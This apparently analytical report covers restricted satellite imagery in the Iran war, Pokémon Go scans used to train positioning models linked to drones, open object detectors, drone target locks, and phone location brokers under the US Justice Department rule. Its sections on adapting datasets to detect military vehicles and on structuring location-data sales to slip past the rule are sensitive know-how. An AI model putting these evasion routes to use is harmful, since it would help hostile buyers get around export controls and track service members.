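Iran also probably did not need Planet's images. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American seller, and Iran had its own satellites and reportedly had help from China and Russia. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, seemed resigned to being watched from space. He said in April that this transparency was "just the way it is" and that the military should include commercial images in its war games.

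Lair guessed that the reason for the indefinite hold was embarrassment, because open sources had revealed dead schoolgirls and American casualties. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager who now works on a non-profit satellite, also suspected that the aim was to limit what the public could see. Neither had direct evidence of motive, and the government agencies CJR approached declined to comment or did not reply.

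The area covered by the restrictions is better evidence than these suspicions. The hold included Gaza and parts of Lebanon, where the United States officially had no troops. Protecting allied forces might explain some of that, but protecting American bases alone would have required a much smaller area. The case for delaying images of the areas around bases by 96 hours is strong, and the case for a two-week delay is reasonable, but nobody has publicly justified withholding eight-month-old images of a destroyed town.

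### What journalists and researchers lost

The loss of images mattered most in the first one to three days after a strike. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that competing accounts can still be challenged in that period. At Minab, Planet's pictures showed the damage to a site that outsiders could not reach. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that even a two-week delay forces investigators to qualify their findings until they can confirm them visually. Older pictures still help them work out where someone filmed a video.

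Reporters told CJR that they would have started stories on weapons, troop positions and unreported damage to US assets if the images had not been cut off. Bellingcat had used Planet's daily images to follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and faked their positions. Airwars used them in 2023 to help identify the Israeli vehicles that probably killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah in Lebanon.

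The Washington Post's count of damage to US bases gives an idea of what the hold hid. The count relied largely on pictures from Iranian media. According to Kelevitch (2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*), the reporters checked 109 of 128 such pictures against free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. They also searched Planet's older images and found ten more damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian pictures did not show. Without newer commercial images, they could not produce a complete record.

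Free images fill only some of the gap. Each Sentinel-2 pixel is 10 metres across on the ground, so a house may be one or two pixels. In 2023 Ballinger built a tool that uses European satellite data to find destruction in Gaza, but he needs sharper commercial images to tell what kind of building was hit and what weapon hit it. The restrictions also hampered people who monitor Iran's nuclear sites or check whether refugee camps are safe.

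### How far foreign sellers undo a cut-off

Airbus kept selling satellite images, which CJR says cost in the low hundreds of dollars each. Reporters also bought images from resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

In July 2026, after a US request, the European Union ordered a 24-hour delay on free Sentinel images of the Gulf of Oman. Two weeks later it withdrew the published decision but kept the delay in place, as Williams (2026) found in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*. Williams also found an unannounced delay, in force since 28 March, that covered all of Gaza and part of the West Bank. An EU spokesperson said this delay was meant to reduce threats arising from the war with Iran and had nothing to do with events in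 Gaza. The EU said that it does not normally make such procedures public (Noovo Info, *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient*, 2026).

A cut-off therefore works best against a user with no other supplier. Losing one image library affected Ukraine immediately, and a small newsroom may be unable to afford Airbus images. Iran was better protected than either, so the hold probably hindered reporters more than it hindered Iran, even though Iran was the stated reason for it.

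Withholding images may also drive customers away from American companies. Rivals have used Planet's hold on images as a selling point, though Planet's revenue rose 42 per cent in the quarter when the hold began. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites made with Iceye, a Finnish company, but Finland must follow EU export rules. Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states have only exchanged one dependence for another.

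### When the regulator is also the customer

Under human rights due diligence, Planet had to weigh two harms. An attacker might use a recent image to kill soldiers or civilians, but withholding images might help an army conceal the civilians it had killed. The US government was badly placed to judge between these harms because it wanted its troops protected, had bombed a school, licensed Planet and was one of its largest customers.

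Planet's checks also served mainly to keep images from people who might publish them, while core customers, very likely including armed forces involved in the war, received theirs immediately. Due diligence would also include checking what those armed forces did with the images. The Business and Human Rights Centre wrote to Planet about the hold in May and got no answer, according to the Centre's page *Planet Labs suspends access to Iran satellite imagery indefinitely at U.S. request*.

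A company in this position can't easily refuse its regulator, but it can ask for the request in writing and publish the area affected and a date for reviewing the restriction. It could also make a standing exception for investigations of civilian harm, releasing images to investigators after a short delay and having someone outside the company hear appeals. Planet deserves some credit for telling customers about the government's request, which is more than the EU did when it delayed images of Gaza. But Planet set no end date other than the end of the war.

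The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the satellite image industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. If the plan replaces quiet requests with formal orders under the 2020 rules, companies and reporters will at least know which area and period are restricted and can contest them.

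## Civilian maps, open datasets and open models in autonomous drones

Planet could withhold images of the Gulf because its customers constantly need new ones. But a drone that carries its own map and trained model needs nothing more from the people who supplied the data. Those people include players of a phone game and academics who put their work online for anyone to use.

### How a camera works out where it is

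A GPS receiver calculates its position from radio signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. These arrive so weak that a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver reports a false position (spoofing). Armies jam and spoof drones and GPS-guided missiles in Ukraine and in the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones*.

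Visual positioning uses a camera instead. Software finds features in the picture, small patches that are easy to recognise again, such as the corner of a window, and looks for the same features in a stored three-dimensional map. Each match supplies two numbers, how far across and how far up the picture the point appears. The software must find six unknowns, three for the camera's position and three for the direction it faces. Three matches therefore give just enough equations, but they can leave up to four possible answers, and a fourth match usually identifies the right one. In practice the software uses many more matches and discards any that are inconsistent with the rest. DroneXL, a drone news site, writes that two reference points can be enough, which is true if another sensor measures which way is down.

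Software can calculate the distance to a building from its width on the map and its width in the picture. Suppose a camera squarely faces a building that is 40 metres wide on the map and 400 pixels wide in the picture. If the camera's focal length, a measure of its magnification, is 1,000 pixels, the building is 1,000 × 40 ÷ 400 = 100 metres away. If the software places one corner four pixels too far out, the measured width becomes 404 pixels and the calculated distance about 99 metres.

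Radio jamming does not affect the matching of camera images to a map, but other conditions do. Niantic Spatial's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026) lists dense tree cover, unmapped interiors, open ocean and desert. The company's system also used to need a rough starting position, usually from GPS, which a jammer blocks. Without that position, the software has to search a whole region's map for a matching wall, and many walls look alike.

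Ukrainian drone makers have had to solve this problem repeatedly. DroneXL reports that one of them, FirePoint, built seven generations of navigation system in about three years and ended up with one that matches the terrain below using a cheap night camera.

### From a game to a positioning model

Pokémon Go, which the American company Niantic released in 2016, sends players to real places to catch virtual creatures. From 2021 they could earn extra items by filming short videos of landmarks. These scans were optional, and Niantic asked separately for permission to keep the footage. The game's terms gave the company a "transferable, royalty-free perpetual licence" to use players' recordings and make new works from them, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*. DroneXL adds that Niantic could also sublicense the scans to other firms.

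Niantic openly described training models on them in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024), published on its own website. In the conventional part of the work, software compares overlapping pictures of a place, such as a statue, and calculates where each camera stood and where each point on the statue lies. Niantic also trained small neural networks for each place, which store the map in their weights instead of in a list of points. Given a new picture of the statue, these networks help position the camera to within centimetres.

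By November 2024 Niantic had trained more than 50 million of these networks, with about 3 million weights each on average. A network trained only on images of the front of a church can't place a camera standing behind it. Niantic planned to address this with a single "large geospatial model" that would use what the local networks had learned from thousands of churches to make a good guess at what the back of that one looks like.

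### What the 30 billion counts

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that a US defence contractor was preparing to put this technology into drones. English-language reports, including those by DroneXL and the games site Kotaku, said players had made about 30 billion scans.

The 30 billion figure almost certainly counts images rather than scans. Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*, describes 30 billion images taken at ground level, and Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* also counts images. Brachmann and Prisacariu reported about a million new scans a week, each containing hundreds of images. At that rate, 30 billion scans would have taken nearly 580 years. If a scan holds 200 images, 30 billion images would need 150 million scans, which would have taken just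 under three years.

Niantic's scans covered far fewer places, 10 million in 2024, so 30 billion images would average 3,000 per place. Some of the images may have come from its other games or its scanning app, Scaniverse, which also fed the maps. Niantic Spatial, the company that now holds the scans, says they showed public points of interest "such as statues and fountains". The scans are therefore a very dense record of small spots. An army crossing open country would pass few of them, and a drone overhead would see them from an angle that no player filmed.

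The scans are more useful for training models. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's technology chief, told Fortune that the company treats player data as "very high-quality ground training data for other lower-quality datasets". Where players have filmed a place thoroughly, engineers know the right answer and can train a model to find it from poor pictures. The model can then do the same in towns that no player has scanned.

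### What Niantic Spatial and Vantor deny and accept

In May 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, for $3.5 billion. Niantic's mapping business became a separate firm, Niantic Spatial, which says it started with $250 million. The new firm kept the original scans. The A.V. Club (2026) quotes its statement that scanning in the game and the sharing of new data ended as part of the move to Scopely.

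Niantic's founder, John Hanke, previously ran Keyhole, a mapping firm whose services supported US troops in Iraq. In 2003 Keyhole took money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund.

On 16 December 2025 Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, the satellite company. According to Vantor (2025), its Raptor software matches a drone's camera feed to a terrain model the company built from satellite images, while Niantic Spatial's software matches the view from ground vehicles or headsets to its own model. Because both use the same coordinates, a person on the ground and a drone above can send each other an object's position without GPS.

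In early joint tests the companies reported errors of about 1.5 metres in many situations, compared with five metres for ordinary GPS. They did not say where they ran the tests or whether anyone was jamming GPS at the time.

So the drone in this design finds its own position from satellite data, and the game contributes to the ground half. The A.V. Club corrected an article that said Pokémon Go data trained drones. But Niantic Spatial also offers drone makers its own positioning on its defence sales page, *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations*. In Hayden (2026, *Ground Truth*), the company describes a version that gives a rough position anywhere, without earlier scans of the site, and switches to centimetre accuracy inside a mapped zone.

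Both firms deny that Vantor received any scans, but according to the Guardian report *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026), they accept that the scans trained Niantic's models. Vantor had earlier told Trouw that it would not use the game's data, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans.

GeekWire reports that the global system Niantic Spatial released in April 2026 was trained partly on billions of players' images. The company therefore understated the scans' role when it told Trouw that they had trained an "early version" of its navigation model. However, it says it now increasingly trains its models on business customers' data.

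Niantic Spatial's main defence is that its models are the product of training, "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans". This distinction matters for privacy. Floris De Hingh, a Dutch player, told Trouw that he had scanned the inside of his own flat, and a customer who receives only a model does not get his video. The distinction matters much less to a player who objects to military use, because the local network for a fountain comes from people's scans of that fountain and serves the purpose an army would want the scans for.

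No evidence so far shows the joint system being used in a war. In June 2026 both companies said the partnership was at an early stage. No headline on Niantic Spatial's *News* page since the announcement names Vantor, and the page runs to 12 November. Niantic Spatial has meanwhile moved closer to defence buyers. It calls itself a "dual-use" supplier and says that two marketplaces US military agencies use to find technology listed its positioning system in May and June (Niantic Spatial; Niantic Spatial, 2026). The listings make purchases easier but do not show that any agency has bought the system.

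Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at TU Delft, told Trouw that the system would not have advanced so quickly without the players. He did not object to all military use, and said it would be good if the system helped Ukraine win a just war, but he complained that companies mislead players about where their data goes. The criticism is fair, since the licence covers every future use in one sentence, although "mislead" is a strong word for a company that asked permission and published what it was doing. Players agreed to help build a map, and most had no reason to think about who might buy the model.

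### Open detectors and pictures from above

Visual positioning gets a drone to the right area, but the drone needs an object detector to recognise a vehicle there. Anyone can download a good one. The best-known family is YOLO, short for "you only look once", which Joseph Redmon and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere introduced in 2015. Earlier detectors examined thousands of patches of a picture separately, whereas YOLO processes the whole picture in one pass, which makes it fast enough for live video on a small computer.

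The usual published versions of these detectors come already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, including car, bus and truck. Most of the photographs were taken at street level, so a detector trained on them is poor at recognising vehicles from above. Other datasets provide overhead images. In 2018 the Pentagon's innovation unit and NGA released xView, which has about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, in satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimetres. Universities have published others, including VisDrone, a Chinese collection filmed from drones over cities.

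None of xView's 60 classes is a military vehicle, and its only tanks are storage tanks and railway tank cars. Engineers can still use it to build a detector for military vehicles. A network trained on many overhead pictures learns to respond to edges, shadows, wheels and the general look of a vehicle from above. Engineers keep most of what it has learned and continue training it on a much smaller set of labelled pictures of the vehicles they want to find. The expensive general labelling, which Maven had to pay for, is already done and free.

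xView suits some drones better than others. An armoured vehicle seven metres long covers about 23 pixels in its images. With the camera from the earlier example, the same vehicle covers 23 pixels from 300 metres straight above and 140 from 50 metres. A small attack drone also approaches at a slant, so footage from other drones is a closer match, and both armies in Ukraine have recorded a great deal of it. Which open datasets went into a particular weapon is usually impossible to say from outside.

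In February 2020 Redmon said he had stopped doing computer vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". Two months later other researchers published YOLOv4, an improved version, and more versions have followed without his involvement.

### Attacks that continue after the radio link fails

Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who steers by live video. The pilot often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, because the target carries a jammer or the drone has dropped behind a hill or a row of trees.

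Drones commonly use a target lock to keep attacking after the control link fails. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software then follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it. The software needn't recognise what it is following, so it may involve no military training data. Because the pilot chooses the target after launch, most of these drones fall outside the definition of autonomous targeting used here, unless a detector picks the target itself.

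Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian drone called V2U could search for and select targets on its own. The agency had taken apart recovered examples and found a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia processor, which it said gave the drone this ability. DroneXL describes a downed Russian drone that navigated by comparing its camera feed with terrain images loaded beforehand. A teardown is good evidence of what the hardware allows, but it can't show how often a drone chose its own target or chose wrongly. The agency that took apart the V2U is also at war with the country that made it.

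Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation in the final stretch of flight raised the share of Ukrainian drones that engaged their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A unit would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These counts add little to the percentages, since a 12 per cent success rate implies about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate implies 1.3. Bondar drew largely on interviews with Ukrainians who make and use the systems.

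Other estimates of the starting success rate are higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, wrote in February 2025 that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones reached their target. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a drone team, counted hits on the intended target in 43 per cent of his team's sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent once he included missions that the team had to abort.

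Jajcay's two figures show how much a success rate depends on its denominator. In an invented example, a unit launches 100 drones. Thirty crash or lose their signal on the way, and 70 arrive within view of a target. Of those 70, 20 hit without a lock and 55 hit with one. The lock therefore raises the success rate from 20 to 55 per cent of drones launched, or from 29 to 79 per cent of drones that arrived. A seller who compares 20 per cent of launches with 79 per cent of arrivals can claim a fourfold gain when the true gain is a little under threefold.

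None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which the same crews flew drones with and without the software against similar targets. They are best read as evidence that a lock helps a lot when jamming near the target is the main cause of failure. Users reported success rates of 70–80 per cent in good conditions, but those rates may already be out of date because both sides change their jammers so quickly. "Success" here means reaching the chosen vehicle, whether or not it was a lawful target. For a drone that chooses its own targets, how often it chooses lawful ones is more important.

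### Licences that restrict use

The players' scans, the public datasets and the published detectors all came with terms that a supplier could try to use to keep its work out of weapons.

Most current licence terms don't try to prevent military use. The Pokémon Go licence restricted players' rights but put few limits on Niantic's. xView's licence forbids commercial use, which might bind a company that sells drones but is poorly suited to stopping an army. Ultralytics, a company that maintains popular later versions of YOLO, uses an open-source licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to publish their code. A drone maker that distributes a modified version and keeps its code secret may breach that licence, but using the software in attacks does not. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence may not exclude any field of use, so software whose licence bans weapons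 work doesn't count as open source.

Some publishers restrict how their models may be used. Meta barred military uses of Llama, its downloadable language model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had used it to build a military chatbot. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else, since it could not take back a downloaded file. The same month, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

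A licence therefore restrains firms that have lawyers, investors and assets in a country where the publisher can sue. It might keep a European drone start-up from using a dataset, but it would not stop the makers of Russia's V2U drone. In this war, the ban would therefore burden Ukraine's suppliers more than Russia's.

Contract terms work better in a direct sale like the one between Niantic Spatial and Vantor. Niantic Spatial could allow use for navigation, forbid use in weapon guidance, and require Vantor to impose the same limit on its customers. Its spokesperson told IGN, a games site, that the company works with partners to ensure its products "are used in a responsible manner that upholds human rights and ethical principles". PocketGamer.biz's account of the statement doesn't mention any use that the company would refuse.

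### Tracing data after training

Van den Hoven told Trouw that nobody can trace the original contributions once a model has been trained on enough data. But DroneXL is too pessimistic in concluding that Vantor's denial is impossible to disprove, because Niantic's engineers had to choose which scans to train on. If they kept a record for each version of the model, Niantic could quickly settle the question that Vantor declined to answer.

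Without such a record, investigators can examine the model. Models usually make smaller errors on pictures they trained on than on similar new ones, so an unusually small error suggests that a picture was in the training set. For one picture this is weak evidence. Suppose engineers trained a model on 100 of 10,000 candidate pictures, and a test for small errors flags 90 per cent of those 100 and 5 per cent of the rest. The test flags 90 pictures that were in the training set and 495 that were not, so a flagged picture has only about a 15 per cent chance of having been used.

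The use of a whole collection is easier to detect. If a university tests 1,000 pictures from its dataset, the test should flag about 50 if the engineers used none of them and about 900 if they used them all. The owner of a large dataset might well be able to prove that it was used, though De Hingh probably never could for his scans. Publishers can also mark their images in advance. Facebook researchers showed in 2020 that tiny changes to images, invisible to a person, left a detectable trace in a model trained on them, even when only 1 per cent of the training images had been changed.

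An army won't open its models to these tests, but armed drones crash and the other side collects them. If the drone's computer survives and its maker did not encrypt the weights, an investigator can examine the detector directly, which outsiders cannot do with a targeting system on a classified network. However, further training on other pictures weakens the traces these tests look for, and military developers normally finish by training on their own footage.

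Written records are similarly incomplete. The general detector may be well documented, but the record tends to stop when a military developer takes over, because armies keep such details secret. A good record can show that a public model was trained on a public dataset, but someone else has to show that the weapon uses that model.

### Deleting a trained model

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which owned the photo-storage app Ever, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photos, as well as photos it had kept from closed accounts. The company had marketed its face recognition to police forces and the military, among others. The case rested on deceptive statements to users, so Niantic's published terms and opt-in would make a similar case against it harder, even if most players never read the terms.

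Niantic Spatial could remove the influence of players' scans more easily from some types of model than from others. Each local network covers one place, so the company could delete the networks for a fountain, for example, and train new ones on scans from players who did not object. The large geospatial model combines what it learned from all the places, so to remove one group's contribution reliably, engineers would have to retrain it without those scans. Researchers are working on methods that need less computation, called machine unlearning, but it is hard to check that they have removed everything.

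Deletion also affects only the copies that the company controls. If customers send their pictures to Niantic Spatial's servers and get positions back, the company can replace the model overnight. Its defence page raises the possibility of "air-gapped" installations, which have no connection to outside networks. A model on such a computer, or aboard a drone, stays unchanged until the owner updates it.

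Open datasets are even harder to recall. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million pictures of faces, after criticism that the people in them had not consented. Two years later, Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found that researchers were still using copies of it and datasets derived from it.

Niantic Spatial is in a better position than Microsoft was, because it never published the scans and it regularly releases new versions of its models. Before the next release, it could ask the players who made the scans, through Scopely if necessary, whether they agree to defence use, and leave out the scans of those who refuse or don't answer. This would not change the models customers already have, and the company would probably lose most of the scans, because many players, including De Hingh, have left the game and would never see the question.

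## Phone location data and the US rule on selling it abroad

Pokémon Go players chose to film landmarks, but phone owners give away their location with much less effort, because an ordinary app can send it to companies they have never heard of. Armed forces have bought such records, and since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has set limits on selling them to six countries.

### From an app to a broker

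An app that shows the weather or prayer times has a good reason to ask for the phone's location. Once the owner agrees, the coordinates can be passed on well beyond the app.

Many app developers use software development kits, bundles of ready-made code from other firms, and some kits send the phone's coordinates back to the firm that wrote them. X-Mode, a US location broker, offered such a kit and paid developers by the number of users. Cox (2020) reported in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps* that an app with 50,000 daily users in the United States earned $1,500 a month, or three cents a user. About 400 apps contained the kit. X-Mode's chief executive said the company tracked 25 million devices a month in the United States and 40 million elsewhere.

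Brokers can also collect locations from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advert, an exchange sends details of the phone, often including its location, to many possible advertisers, who bid within a fraction of a second. All of them receive the details, including those that don't win the space.

Both kinds of record usually carry the phone's advertising ID, a number that Apple's and Google's systems assign so that advertisers can recognise the same phone in different apps. A broker can use the ID to link a location recorded through a weather app to one recorded through a game.

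Apps and brokers then sell the data to other brokers. The Markup's *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People's Location* (2022) reported that the family-safety app Life360 sold precise locations to about a dozen companies, including X-Mode. Subscribers can receive new records daily, or hourly from some sellers, according to heise online's *Missing Link*. After a few resales, it may be impossible to trace a record to its source. A Florida broker told reporters that its data on US personnel in Germany came from Eskimi, a Lithuanian advertising company, but Eskimi denied this, according to Wired. CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* treats the Lithuanian origin as established, which goes beyond the evidence.

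### How a few points identify a person or a base

Brokers often call these records anonymous because they carry an ID instead of a name. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each accurate only to the hour and the nearest phone mast, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people.

In a hypothetical town, a broker's file covers 50,000 phones. Fifty of them are in one block of flats overnight, and one phone in 200 is at a certain office on weekdays. If home and workplace are unrelated, only 0.25 phones on average would match both places by chance. A buyer who knows that an officer lives in those flats and works at that office, and finds one phone that matches both, has therefore probably found the officer's phone.

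Reporters did much the same with real data. For *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies to Nuclear Vaults*, Cameron and Mehrotra (2024) worked with two German newsrooms to analyze a US broker's free sample of 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. They followed one phone from a house near Wiesbaden on a 15-minute commute to the US Army's European headquarters. They also found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany.

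At Büchel, a German air base that reportedly holds up to 15 US nuclear weapons, the sample contained 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices, enough to map the main entrances and busy areas. Sherman (2024) argues in *Tackling Data Brokerage Threats to American National Security* that an attacker can learn when a building is least occupied without identifying anyone. Not every phone belongs to a soldier, and devices from Ramstein Air Base also appeared at the base's schools.

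### What US forces bought

Cox found two ways that phone location data reached the US military. In April 2020 US Special Operations Command, which directs the country's special forces, bought extra licences for Locate X, a tool made by Babel Street. The purchase also included text-analysis software and cost about $90,600 in total. Locate X users can draw a shape on a map, see every device Babel Street has recorded there and follow any of them to other places. The command confirmed the purchase and said that it supported missions overseas.

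X-Mode sold phone location data to defence contractors. Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, sent its users' coordinates and the names of their wifi networks to X-Mode. X-Mode's website had listed two military contractors, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Systems & Technology Research, as customers. Its lawyers told Senator Ron Wyden's staff that it sold data from phones in the United States to US military customers through contractors, but would not name them.

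Cox showed that Muslim Pro supplied X-Mode and that X-Mode supplied military contractors. Later accounts often combine this line with the other and describe special forces as buyers of prayer-app data, which he did not show. Some Muslim Pro records probably reached an armed force, since X-Mode described its work with military contractors as international and partly for counter-terrorism, but Cox could not trace any record that far.

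Several developers did not know that X-Mode had military customers. Antoine Vianey, whose spirit-level app had more than ten million downloads, said he cared who his business partners were but had not noticed the two contractors listed on X-Mode's site. X-Mode later removed several names from that page, so developers who checked afterwards would have learnt less.

Muslim Pro stopped sharing data with X-Mode after Cox's article. In December 2020 Apple and Google told developers to remove X-Mode's software kit from their apps. The two companies could cut off a broker in weeks because developers depend on their app stores, but the ban covered only X-Mode's kit.

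### Purchase and use in a strike

A purchase doesn't show what the buyer did with the data. US forces have used phone location data from other sources to aim drone strikes, but Cox knew of no specific operation that used records from apps.

The strongest sign of hostile use of phone location data comes from the Iran war. In a reply to Congress on 14 April 2026, US Central Command cited "multiple threat reports" that an adversary was using location records sold on the open market against its personnel in the region. Senator Wyden's office (2026) published the reply with a letter from 14 members of Congress, who presented the reply as the first official confirmation of such targeting in a war zone. The reply is less definite, because its phrase "target or surveil" covers spying as well as attacks, and it names no country or strike. According to Lawfare, a US national security law site, the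 adversary was probably Iran.

The lawmakers tried and failed to get more details from the military, according to Satter (2026) in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*. The public record shows that armed forces buy this data and that an enemy has probably exploited it, but nobody has publicly tied a broker's record to a particular missile strike.

The military can also stop some records from reaching brokers. In April Central Command still let troops carry personal phones and had not fully disabled the advertising ID on official ones. By September the Army and Air Force had disabled the ID on their official devices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices*. Zach Edwards, who co-founded a privacy company, said this would keep those devices out of many bulk sales, but that apps might still allow tracking in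 more complicated ways. The change applies only to devices the military manages, so personal phones remain the larger gap.

### The Justice Department's rule

Since 8 April 2025, the rule has forbidden Americans and US companies to knowingly sell certain personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. "Knowingly" includes cases where the seller should have known. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes the rule's provisions as "effectively export controls".

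The ban also extends to "covered persons" connected with those countries. FTI Consulting's *The DOJ's Data Security Program* explains that the department can add names to this group, which also includes companies at least half owned by a listed country or another covered person, their employees, and people who live mainly in a listed country.

Location data counts as precise if it places a device within 1,000 metres. Coordinates rounded to two decimal places still count as precise, because the rounding moves a point by 800 metres at most. Rounding to one decimal place moves many points by several kilometres, but makes the data nearly useless for finding a building.

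The ban applies once a buyer gets precise locations for more than 1,000 US devices within any 12 months, whether in one sale or several related ones, according to the *Data Security Program Cheat Sheet*. The rule sets no minimum for data about the government, which covers precise locations inside any of the hundreds of areas it lists by coordinates and data that the seller markets as linked to government or military personnel.

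A US broker may sell to a foreign buyer outside the six countries only if the contract forbids the buyer to pass the data on to one of those countries or to a covered person. The broker must also report any breach it knows of or suspects. *US DPA Attachment 2*, part of the advertising company Adagio's standard terms, forbids the recipient to resell, sub-license or lease the data to the six countries, or to let others do so.

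The audit duties cover only hiring, investment and supplier contracts that would give a covered person access to the data. The rule allows these contracts under security conditions. Companies that have them must identify their data flows, verify their suppliers and pay for an independent audit every year, as Riley reports in *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force*. A broker that only sells a file to a company outside the six countries the rule restricts needs the contract clause but no annual audit.

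### One sale under the rule

Suppose a broker in Ohio holds a month of location records for 400,000 phones around the Gulf, 1,500 of which belong to Americans, many of them soldiers. A marketing company in Hong Kong, which the rule treats as part of China, offers to buy the records. The sale would be illegal because 1,500 American phones is above the rule's threshold.

If the broker deletes the records of 600 American phones, it can legally sell the locations of the other 900 to the Hong Kong company, provided that no record falls inside a listed area and the broker doesn't advertise the file as covering soldiers.

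A company in Dubai then offers to buy the complete file. The broker finds no owner from a listed country, adds the clause and sells. If the company is a front for Iran, it can agree to the clause and still send the file to Tehran the same day. The broker could plant records of phones that don't exist, as sellers of mailing lists plant false addresses, and look for them in other firms' data. That might expose a resale to another broker, but not a transfer to an army that doesn't share the file.

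A more careful buyer could use two companies with no visible connection, each buying the records of 750 of the American phones. Both sales would stay below the threshold, so neither contract would need the clause. A front company registered in the United States would also avoid the clause, because it would normally count as an American buyer.

These evasions work only if the broker is careless or doesn't want to know. But in 2023 Sherman and colleagues bought health, financial and family data about named, active-duty service members from US brokers, who did almost nothing to verify the buyers' identity. Requiring brokers to identify the real owner of every foreign buyer, and auditing those checks, would suit this trade better than the current audit requirement.

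### Enforcement so far

The Justice Department said that until 8 July 2025 it would not prioritise civil cases against companies trying in good faith to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine (*DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators*). But in May 2026 the department's page on the programme listed no enforcement action.

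The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has acted more publicly under a separate 2024 law on selling Americans' data to foreign adversaries. On 9 February 2026 it wrote to 13 companies after finding that they had offered information on whether people were in the armed forces, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). The letters were reminders and carried no penalties.

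Private citizens can't sue under the Justice Department's rule, but some have used it to support claims under wiretap laws. A proposed class action in California accuses Google of breaking the rule by sharing users' data with the Chinese retailer Temu, according to Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says*.

Lawfare reports that 33 brokers told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in 2025. The state uses that term for governments and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The disclosures don't prove a breach of the federal rule, since the data may have been harmless or below the threshold, but the department could start by questioning those 33 companies.

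### People the rule doesn't protect

The rule protects only Americans' data, so in the Ohio example it does not cover the other 398,500 phones. It does not stop a US broker from selling location data on a German officer or a Somali shopkeeper to a Chinese company. Other laws may apply, but CSIS considers European privacy law insufficient against this trade. Germany's domestic intelligence agency recently warned defence companies that foreign services could use location data to work out where their staff live and how they travel.

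The rule exempts official US government business, so it does not stop the Pentagon from buying location data. Senator Wyden's office says the Defense Intelligence Agency has told Congress that it buys and searches location data from phones in the United States without a warrant. The military therefore helps pay for an industry that also exposes its own troops. Banning only military purchases would probably not end the market, because most of its money comes from advertising.

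### Personal data in commercial AI models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that limits on selling data don't stop personal information from reaching the military through foundation models, general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on personal information that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. Even people who can only query a finished model can sometimes recover pieces of its training data, and attempts to remove someone's data from a model can expose that person further. Armed forces are adapting commercial models for surveillance and targeting.

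Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that such models can link data collected for advertising to military target lists. They want developers to keep personal data out of training and governments to extend their data restrictions to the models. They also suggest that armed forces may have to do without commercial models.

Khlaaf and colleagues mention Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems, as a warning, but concede that neither is a foundation model. Most of their examples of foundation models in targeting were sales pitches and proposals. Commercial models have since been used in real operations, including Claude in Maven Smart System, but the public accounts don't describe Claude as drawing on personal details memorised in training.

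Extracting location data from a model is also a poor substitute for buying it. Attackers mostly recover text that appeared many times in the training data, and they can't count on finding a particular person. Even a perfect copy of last year's movements would not show where a soldier slept last night, but a broker may sell that record cheaply.

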